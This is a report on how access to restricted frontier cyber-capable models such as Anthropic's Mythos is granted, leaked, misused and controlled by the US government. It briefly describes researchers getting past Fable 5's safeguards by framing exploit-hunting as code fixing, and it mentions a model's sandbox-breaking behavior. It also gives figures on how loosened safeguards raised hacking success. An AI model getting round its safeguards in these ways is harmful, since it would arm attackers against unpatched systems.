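# Authorised access to frontier AI models: how outside organisations and foreign staff affect security

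## How outsiders get access to a frontier model, and what they can reach

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers sell most of these models to anyone who will pay, but they choose who can use a few of them, because those models are good at something dangerous. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and did not plan to release to the public. Some 50 organisations could use it from that day. The model is good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are pieces of code that use a flaw to break into a system. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

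Outside organisations got access through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's trusted-access programme. Such programmes give vetted users a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot use. Project Glasswing was meant to give the owners of important software a head start, because other developers would soon have models as good at hacking and some might release them without protections. Two months later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) put the gap at six to twelve months. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

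Every organisation on a developer's access list can repair its software sooner, but any of its staff, computers or suppliers could expose the model, or what it finds, to someone the developer would never have approved.

### What access consists of

An authorised party is an organisation or person whom the developer has allowed to use a restricted model or the systems around it. Outsiders usually get query access, which is permission to send requests to a model that stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers. Glasswing partners sent code and instructions to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's interface or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Query access does not include the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

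The difference between hosted access and a copy of the weights matters most when a developer wants to take access back. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models from foreign users, and the company said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The models disappeared from public use within that time, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. Nobody can recall copied weights this way, because whoever has them can run the model without the developer for as long as they like.

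Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Much of what Anthropic now gives vetted users is looser safeguards. In November 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations, and the two share one underlying model, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains. Fable's filters block exploit writing and penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system with its owner's consent), while Mythos has looser filters.

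How far Anthropic loosens its safeguards depends on the customer. Since October 2026 it has sorted vetted security users into three tiers: Defense Access for ordinary security teams, Red Team Access for people who test systems by attacking them with permission, and Specialized Access for the few who test systems such as power grids. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic ran with another of its models, Claude Opus 5.5, on ten multistage hacking challenges with five attempts at each. Under the public safeguards, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, 46 attempts hit a block at some point and four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, nothing blocked the model, and it completed 34 of the 50. This was a small test by the developer itself, but only the safeguard settings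 changed, and a jump from 0 to 34 is hard to put down to chance.

If the public and restricted products share an underlying model, a thief who copies the weights behind the public one also has the restricted one, because filters that run alongside a model are not copied with its weights. Limiting Mythos to a short list of users does not reduce that risk.

An attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could get into a system or take something out of it. Anthropic says the systems of Glasswing's partners make up "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface", and the programme exists to shrink that surface. But each new login to the model adds to the model's own attack surface.

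### Leakage, misuse and compromise

Leakage means that a model's weights, its outputs, or secrets such as training methods reach unauthorised parties. Outputs matter because a rival can collect them in bulk for distillation, which is training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic says this already happens to its models on an industrial scale, and that the copies can lack the original's safeguards.

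The other reason is specific to models that find flaws. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic thinks the true figure is at least five times higher. By June, Anthropic said, the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities. Until somebody installs the patch, an attacker could use a write-up of the flaw to exploit it, and a copy of that write-up may well be on a partner's computers. A partner can therefore cause serious damage by losing a document, even if nobody gains access to the model.

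Misuse by a permitted user is a different problem, in which someone with a valid login uses the model to attack a target without authorisation. An insider is someone who misuses access they legitimately hold. The insider could be one resentful engineer or a whole organisation acting on instructions from its owners or its government. An organisation is harder to catch because the colleagues who might have noticed the misuse are involved in it.

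In a compromise, an outsider takes over a permitted user's account. The thief may steal a password, infect a laptop, or copy an API key, the string of characters that lets a program send requests in the account holder's name. Vetting the account holder's character or nationality would not have prevented this, because the account holder has done nothing wrong. The thief's requests look like a customer's to the developer.

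A real incident can combine all of these, as when a thief logs in as an engineer, has the model write an exploit, and then sells it. Each still needs separate treatment because the remedy for one may do nothing for another. Background checks, for example, address misuse, while better login security mainly addresses compromise.

### Who the authorised parties are

The table groups authorised parties by what they can access. The last column lists what each kind of access makes possible, whether or not anyone has done it.

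| Authorised party | Who comes with it | What it can normally reach | The worst it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own staff | Employees in many roles, some of them foreign nationals | Internal systems and unreleased models; for some staff, the weights | Copy the weights or hand over training secrets |
| Contractors (third-party vendors, which work for the developer and may hold logins to its systems) | Their employees and subcontractors | Whatever the job requires, which may include test versions of models | Pass on a login, or let an intruder in through it |
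| Cloud hosts | Engineers, data-centre operators, equipment suppliers | The machines that hold and run the weights; customers' traffic, depending on the set-up | Copy the weights, or fail to stop someone who does |
| Outside evaluators | Researchers and their own contractors | Query access before release, sometimes with reduced safeguards | Leak dangerous outputs or ways around the safeguards |
| Partner companies | Security teams, administrators, IT suppliers, sometimes clients | Query access with fewer safeguards; the model's findings about their own code | Attack others with the model, distil it, or lose a list of unpatched flaws |
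| Government agencies | Officials, military staff, contractors | Query access, in some cases to separate models for classified work | Use the model for attacks that the developer cannot see, or lose what it found |

Cloud hosts deserve more attention than they usually get, because they have to load a model's weights onto their own machines to serve it, while a partner company with query access never handles the weights. Whether a host's staff could read the weights there depends on encryption and internal rules. Customers care who those staff are. When Mythos 5.2 came to AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for US public bodies, on 30 November 2026, an Amazon director in Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) recommended GovCloud as infrastructure "operated by U.S. citizens".

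One organisation can also appear in several rows. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were both launch partners of Glasswing and hosts of the model, and Google also develops competing models. The UK AI Security Institute is both an evaluator and part of a government. Help Net Security lists it among the three bodies that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. The consulting firm Booz Allen was a Glasswing partner and does much of its business with US agencies.

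Governments also get access in more than one way. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, got Mythos through Glasswing, the same route companies use, according to a US official's account relayed by GovConWire. Agencies that work with secret material can also use a separate line of models, which is open only to people who operate in classified environments, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*.

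### One name on the list, many people

Counts of authorised parties are nearly always counts of organisations, which can range from a single researcher to a multinational. The developer may not know which of an organisation's employees are using the model.

Knowing which company has access to a model can reveal little about who can use it. Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, India, announced in November 2026 that it had gained access to Mythos 5.2. The company says it has more than 3,500 employees, but it did not specify in its statement which of them can use the model or which tier the company is on, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). Data Ingenious plans to apply Mythos to two of its products, and its chief executive wrote on X that Mythos security was "now delivered to our customers".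 That probably means customers get software that Mythos has checked, but it could also be read as access for the customers themselves, which Anthropic's rules would not allow without a separate approval.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) limits each organisation to 75 approved users under Red Team Access and 25 under Specialized Access, the two upper tiers. Every account administrator counts towards these limits. Defense Access has no default limit. On Anthropic's Team plan, it switches on automatically for every user in the organisation. On the larger plans, an administrator chooses who gets it and can add people later without a new application. Anthropic verifies the organisation and the person who applies, and the customer then decides who else gets access.

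Glasswing had about 200 member organisations in June 2026. If each filled the 25 seats of today's strictest tier, 5,000 people would hold the least restricted access on offer. A single large firm with Defense Access could exceed that number. But the work may need very few people. One Booz Allen analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight production systems in twelve days, a job that the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Each firm largely decides how many logins to issue.

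A security firm can get approval to use Claude on a customer's behalf, provided its own staff operate the model and the customer sees only finished work. It can also build the model into a defensive product, provided customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers write their own prompts. Both permitted arrangements add people who influence what the model works on, or receive what it finds, but are not on any list of Mythos users.

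An organisation's ownership can also affect its access. SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, joined Glasswing in June and lost its access within days at the White House's request, over alleged ties to China. Wired identified the company. SK Telecom, which has seven employees in China, denies having such ties. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center of Anthropic's*, the concern was about its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. SK hynix, a memory-chip maker in the same group, had received Mythos in the same expansion. Whether to count the two companies as one authorised party or two, or to count the whole group, depends on which risk is the concern.

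### How many organisations have had Mythos

At the launch on 7 April, eleven named outside partners and "over 40" other organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos model. That is a little more than 50 in total, which Anthropic later rounded to roughly 50. The total was the same in late April, when the NSA was already among the users, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic then proposed adding some 70 companies, which would have brought the total to about 120. The White House opposed the plan, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

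On 2 June the programme grew by more than that plan had foreseen. According to its own announcement, Anthropic extended the partnership to "approximately 150 new organizations" in more than 15 countries, in addition to the first 50 or so. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) accordingly gives a total of about 200, though some accounts leave the impression that 150 was the new total.

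Probably fewer than 200 organisations were actually using the model, because each newcomer had to meet security requirements before getting access. Reports differ, for example, on whether ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, got access. The Financial Times reported that it had, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Bloomberg later reported, according to Outlook Business, that ENISA had been invited but Anthropic then told it that it would not get access.

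On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, went to vetted organisations, and Fable 5, a related model with heavier safeguards, went to the public. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from the rest, so it shut both models off for all customers, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5.

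All outside organisations therefore lost access to Mythos 5, but some Glasswing members went on using the older Mythos Preview. The order did not explicitly mention that model, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Cisco and Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, confirmed that they were still using it. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who kept access, and there is no public figure for how many did.

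Two weeks later, on 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), which quotes the department's letter. Anthropic publicly mentioned only "a set of US organizations", according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). The letter also covered the institutions' "foreign national employees", which was necessary because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. By 1 July the government had lifted its controls and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide. Mythos 5 remained limited to the US group while Anthropic and the government discussed the remaining Glasswing partners, American and foreign, according to The Free Press Journal's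 *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Lifts Export Curbs*.

After the summer, the number of outsiders with access becomes hard to count. In August, Anthropic put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans customers' code for flaws, and promised to bring it to partners' security tools (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). On 6 October, the company folded Glasswing into the three-tier scheme and opened it to applications (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The old Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews each newcomer together with the US government. The bottom tier is much easier to enter. An independent researcher can apply with a passport and a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

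As of early December 2026, Mythos no longer has a fixed list of users. Anthropic's description of the programme sets limits per organisation but gives no total. Business customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the programme. The total is very likely well above 200, though this is inferred from how easy it has become to apply. Anthropic said it wanted this growth, writing in its June announcement that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities.

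### OpenAI's restricted releases

OpenAI has released models in a similar way, but less is public about who got them. By June 2026 it was testing GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model specialised in security work, with selected users, according to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion*. Its general-purpose GPT-5.6 followed on 26 June, the day of the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, and went first to what Semafor calls a short list of government-approved partners. Semafor doesn't give the number of partners, so we can't compare it with Anthropic's hundred or so institutions. The restriction came at least partly from the US government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), published by the German broadcaster DW, reports that OpenAI had received a request to limit the model to vetted partners.

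## The case for a short list approved by government

By the end of June 2026, US officials had a say in who could use the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. This reflects the view that a developer should give a model like Mythos to only a few organisations, each approved by the government. Officials have explained little of their reasoning in public, so some of it has to be inferred from their actions.

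One argument for a short list is that officials can add a wrongly excluded bank a month later, but nobody can undo the damage if they admit a company that leaks. A developer can cut off query access within hours, but it cannot take back a write-up of an unpatched flaw or the answers a rival has collected for distillation. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, has doubts about how the government went about its controls, but he grants that "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated".

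Hoefer describes two tests a government could use. Under an incremental-risk test, officials restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other models. Under a capability test, they restrict any model that can do something dangerous, whatever else is available. The capability test is easier to run, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do or wait for proof that may arrive too late. It could also cover nearly every frontier model. The irreversibility argument is strongest for a model well ahead of its rivals and weakens as they catch up, which Anthropic expected within a year.

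The second argument is that governments have intelligence that developers lack. A developer can check a customer's registration papers and security practices and monitor how it uses the model, but it cannot read intercepted messages and will rarely know which firms a foreign intelligence service has infiltrated. Officials who do know may be unable to tell the developer without exposing their source, but they can still remove a firm from the list. A developer also has commercial reasons to approve customers. Samsung and the memory-chip maker SK hynix both received Mythos in June, and both had invested in Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware. That doesn't show that they got access because they had invested, but a developer has a conflict of interest when it vets its own shareholders.

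A partner's ownership can also create a security risk. Its security team may be honest and competent but still answer to a parent company that depends on a foreign government for permits, factories or customers. The parent can appoint the managers and ask to see their reports. On this view, officials should vet the whole corporate group, because a subsidiary's clean record is weak evidence that its parent is free from foreign pressure.

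### The April objection

White House officials opposed Anthropic's April 2026 plan to add about 70 organisations because they had security concerns and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work, according to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional parties with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

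The government complained about computing capacity because it was a customer worried about its own priority for access, not because of leaks. A customer that also approves the list has an interest in keeping it short.

Anthropic and the government were also fighting in court at the time. Talks over how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's models in classified settings had broken down earlier in the year, and the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. In the same week as the compute dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran Anthropic. Other parts of the government were testing Mythos and trying to repair relations. This doesn't mean that the security concern was a pretext, but it makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether the government's position reflected a judgement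 about risk or its quarrel with the company.

### The removal of SK Telecom

The objection delayed the expansion by weeks at most. The list of new members that Anthropic announced on 2 June soon caused a second dispute. Two unnamed White House officials told the Washington Post that Anthropic had submitted 111 companies and institutions for government approval, then added 50 more without promptly telling anyone. While checking the extra names, the White House found a South Korean telecoms company that it suspected of links to China. Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* relays this account. If it is accurate, it is good evidence for government review, because officials caught something that the developer had missed or thought unimportant.

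Wired reports that this was SK Telecom, that Anthropic revoked the company's access at once, and that nobody had threatened export controls at that point.

The officials were concerned about the Chinese business of SK Group, SK Telecom's parent. SK Telecom itself does very little business in China. Tom's Hardware puts its Chinese revenue at about $1.9 million in 2024. Its ties there were once larger. In 2004 it formed a joint venture with the state-owned carrier China Unicom, and in 2006 it bought $1 billion of China Unicom's convertible bonds, which became a stake of about 6.6%. SK Telecom sold that stake in 2009 and now reports a remaining interest in the joint venture worth roughly $17 million.

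SK Telecom told the Korean press that the anonymous claims "lack verified facts" and that there was no basis for linking it to China. A competitor, LG Uplus, does use equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in its networks, but said it had never applied for Mythos. On 17 June, days after the removal, Anthropic signed a memorandum with South Korea's science ministry that named SK Telecom among its local partners, so it apparently still considered the carrier a respectable business partner.

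The decision looks inconsistent on the published facts. If SK Group's Chinese business was the problem, it should have counted against SK hynix at least as much, yet Tom's Hardware reports a request to remove only SK Telecom. Officials may have had intelligence about SK Telecom in particular, or they may have looked only at an ownership chart. Nobody outside the government can tell which, and this problem arises whenever the case for government approval rests on secret information.

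### The three Commerce letters

After SK Telecom lost its access through an informal request, the government turned to export law on 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence to give Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The requirement applied until further notice, with civil and criminal penalties for breaking it. Lutnick did not explain why it was necessary. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, and Business Standard carries Bloomberg's account.

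Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. With it, the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, without publishing a rule for the whole industry. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, Lutnick relied on two provisions:

- Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" that are essential to national security.
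- Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets it demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The order about foreigners also shut the models off for Americans because it covered foreigners inside the United States. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the country as a "deemed export". A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Anthropic would have had to know every user's immigration status to block only foreign persons. To Anthropic, a French engineer at a bank in Boston looks the same as her American colleagues. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed her and cut off Americans travelling abroad. Many businesses also build Anthropic's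 models into their own products, and Anthropic may never see who uses those products.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. It carried criminal penalties, so a partial shutdown that left access open to someone it covered would have been a serious risk. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, adds that the full shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown affected every American customer.

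In his second letter, dated 26 June, Lutnick told Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards" now allowed certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to the organisations named in Annex A, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5, so its licence requirement stayed in place. According to Semafor, he noted "significant progress" in daily talks and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases.

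Annex A is the clearest example of a short list, because a cabinet secretary had approved every institution on it by name. Two weeks earlier the government had treated nationality as the danger, but with the annex officials checked the employer instead. Under the wording that Semafor quotes, a foreign engineer of any nationality could use Mythos 5 if an approved American company employed him, while an American working for a company outside the annex could not.

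Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the department lifted the export restrictions on both models on 30 June after reviewing the national-security concerns. Mythos 5 nevertheless stayed with the US group for the time being, with Anthropic now keeping to the list by agreement rather than under a legal order.

### What set off the June order

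The better documented explanation is that researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards. They asked the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws, which in effect made it search for vulnerabilities despite filters meant to prevent that. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly took the findings to administration officials himself. Amazon had invested about $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a strong financial reason not to raise a false alarm.

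Anthropic disputes how much the demonstration mattered, though not that it took place. The company said that the demonstration had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other developers' models could do the same. It called the finding "a narrow potential jailbreak" (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and said that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied it to everyone. According to Hoefer, at least one security researcher who saw the work rejects the word jailbreak and calls the work defensive research.

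A second claim is that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and that officials feared the group would distil the model or work out how it was built. This would be far more serious than a clever prompt. But Hoefer notes that the report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue with the company. The claim is also separate from the allegation against SK Telecom, which was about an approved partner's corporate ties.

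Two unnamed officials told The Washington Post that the administration had been considering export controls for several weeks before Amazon's report of the bypass arrived. They said the 50 names that Anthropic added without prompt notice had already damaged the administration's trust in the company's management, and the bypass was the final trigger. Their account is plausible and would explain why a modest finding had such a large effect, but both officials are on one side of the dispute.

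Neither trigger explains the order very well. A bypass of Fable's filters works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so barring foreigners would not have fixed it. If one partner had let in a Chinese group, the obvious remedy was to remove that partner, as the White House had just done with SK Telecom. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that the department simply used the tools it had against what the government saw as a serious threat.

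### The approval system

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), ten days before the first letter. The order told officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can give the government a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the developer and the government then choose those partners together. An earlier plan had allowed the government 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*.

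Trump's order does not clearly require a short list, because it also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The United States has thousands of such organisations, so officials who took that clause seriously would soon have a longer list than the one the White House objected to in April.

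The administration said the framework was complete by the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that an official said "many more" companies were involved. The White House decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reported that the White House showed it to selected companies at a meeting in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it, so some are working largely from memory.

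Outsiders have learned about the contents from people who attended such briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, only if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, a covered model would stay in a high-security environment with limits on staff access and detailed logs of who used it. It was unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments as unresolved.

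The best evidence about the list comes from the government's response to a records request. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the documents in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, and sued four agencies on 1 September. On 30 October the government answered that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would withhold every page. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post by Bot Mutiny, summarises the government's letter and index. The records include the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI developers, nearly all of them emails, that identify the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The Information, which had the government's letter, also reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

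The messages described in the index run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners by email five weeks before the framework was finished. The government also explained that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists submitted to it. It therefore seems that the developer proposes names and the government approves or rejects them. If so, an organisation that no developer has picked as a customer has no obvious way onto the list.

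As of early December 2026, the framework remains unpublished, though officials already help vet newcomers to Anthropic's top tier. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, about a separate voluntary accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. These commitments cover how developers monitor their models but don't specify which customers get access.

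### Objections, and the government's replies

Many lawyers doubt that export law reaches this far. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department's export bureau advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out on Mondaq that those opinions are still on the bureau's website. Congress is considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors think the bureau lacks that power now. Section 744.22 is also about particular countries, while Lutnick's first letter applied to every foreigner. The lawyers know of no precedent for that.

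The government can argue from existing export law, which already covers teaching a controlled technique to a foreign engineer in California. A model that writes an exploit on request may be doing something similar. Reddie describes this reasoning but considers it unsettled, because the weights stay in the United States and only the use of a capability crosses the border. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that Mythos's reported hacking ability gives the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, has asked a court to strike down the order of 12 June. The department lifted the restrictions at the end of that month, so the court may never have to rule on the main question.

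Critics also dispute that the framework is voluntary. The government can point to a clause in Trump's order that rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing. But a developer considering whether to refuse knows what happened to Anthropic in June. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the second letter. The commentary calls the result a de facto licensing regime and cites the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as further proof. OpenAI described that release as a "short-term step" towards wider availability.

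More than 25 organisations from the left and the right have asked the White House to publish the framework. They argue that it favours the large developers who have seen it over smaller and open-source companies, most of which have not (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). In August a White House official told The Next Web that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October the government formally justified the secrecy by claiming that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that the partner list contains confidential business information.

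Some of this is reasonable, because a published list of trusted partners would show attackers whose logins to steal, and the classified tests could show them where the models are strongest. The case for hiding the rules is much weaker. The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified material, although The Next Web had reported in August that nobody had designated it as classified. Officials may have classified it later, or it may refer to secret thresholds. Even then, they could publish the criteria for becoming a partner without naming any partners or releasing any test questions.

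The lack of clear criteria weakens the case for a short list more than the legal doubts do. One person briefed on the framework told Axios that its definition of a covered model amounts to the government saying "you know what I mean". The White House replied only that it "continues to work with industry stakeholders" on implementation. A company in SK Telecom's position cannot find out which tie to China disqualified it, so it doesn't know whether to sell a stake or separate its security team from its parent company. Developers cannot screen for criteria they have never seen, which makes another surprise like the 50 extra names more likely. Hoefer wants a published standard that links test results to specific restrictions. Officials could adopt such a standard and still keep the list short.

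The agencies that approve access also gain it themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats could attract attackers. The reported framework includes logs and secure storage to reduce that risk, but the government has not published how it will check that its own staff follow the rules.

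## The case for many vetted users

The opposing view starts from the fact that no single organisation can repair all the software in use. A hospital might run Windows, scanner software from a small supplier and a booking system written by its own staff. Microsoft can find and fix the flaws in Windows, but only the supplier can fix the scanner software, and probably nobody outside the hospital will look at the booking system. Microsoft's fix also doesn't protect the hospital until somebody there installs it. A model that finds flaws therefore protects the hospital only if several organisations use it or act on its results before an attacker has a similarly good tool.

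Anthropic estimates that millions of organisations and developers are vulnerable to cyberattacks, and an attacker can choose any of them. Supporters of wider vetted access also think that a short list of approved users restrains only those who obey it. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security firm Nozomi Networks, said in SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access* that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". If he is right, a water utility that waits months for approval loses that much of its head start and gains nothing in return.

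Anthropic and OpenAI still want to vet the users of their least restricted models, but they think more organisations could pass than supporters of a short list do.

### Anthropic's reasons for widening Glasswing

Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June 2026 to bring in industries that the first group had mostly lacked, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the newcomers maintain code that governments and many other organisations rely on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

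This argument supports giving access to more users, but only those whose failure would do the most harm. When a big supplier fixes a flaw, its customers get the fix without needing access to Mythos themselves. Everyone else was to get something weaker for the time being. Anthropic offered trusted security teams the tools it had built to help Glasswing partners find flaws faster, and Claude Security then ran on Opus 4.8, a model already on sale to the public.

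Anthropic said it wanted to release models as capable as Mythos to everyone eventually. To do so, it would need safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough not to block legitimate security work. It knew of no developer that had such safeguards. Until then, it planned to extend Glasswing further and to give many more organisations Mythos-level help with particular defensive tasks.

### OpenAI's reasons for admitting thousands

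OpenAI began its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 as a pilot with identity checks and $10 million in credits for defenders. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejects the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company wanted clear criteria, such as proof of identity, and planned to automate the checks over time so that staff would make fewer of the decisions. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

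The two companies were closer than this suggests, because part of their disagreement was about how dangerous each company's models were rather than the principle of restricting access. OpenAI thought its existing safeguards were good enough for a broad release of its current models, while Anthropic thought nobody had adequate safeguards for Mythos. OpenAI also accepted that a model trained to refuse less needs tighter limits, and initially gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, its first such model, only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

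### How OpenAI admits people, and what they get

OpenAI's access programme is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products that it launched in May 2026. Since August it has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most security teams and Daybreak Red for people who write exploits or attack systems with permission. An individual can apply only for Blue, and OpenAI describes the process roughly as follows:

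1. The applicant, who must be at least 18, takes out an eligible paid plan.
2. The applicant turns on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and login codes sent by email or text message. At least one of the replacement login methods must be a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it.
3. The applicant proves their identity.
4. OpenAI reviews the application. It considers the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, so someone who completes the first three steps can still fail.

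Any employee of a company can start an application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask what security work the company does and how it plans to use the model. After approval, the looser safeguards apply only once an administrator turns them on for chosen employees or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, the employee also has to turn them on before making a request. Approved companies can work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't pass their access on to customers.

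The table shows what each level unlocked at the end of November 2026, according to OpenAI.

| Level | Who can get it | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | General models with normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general models |
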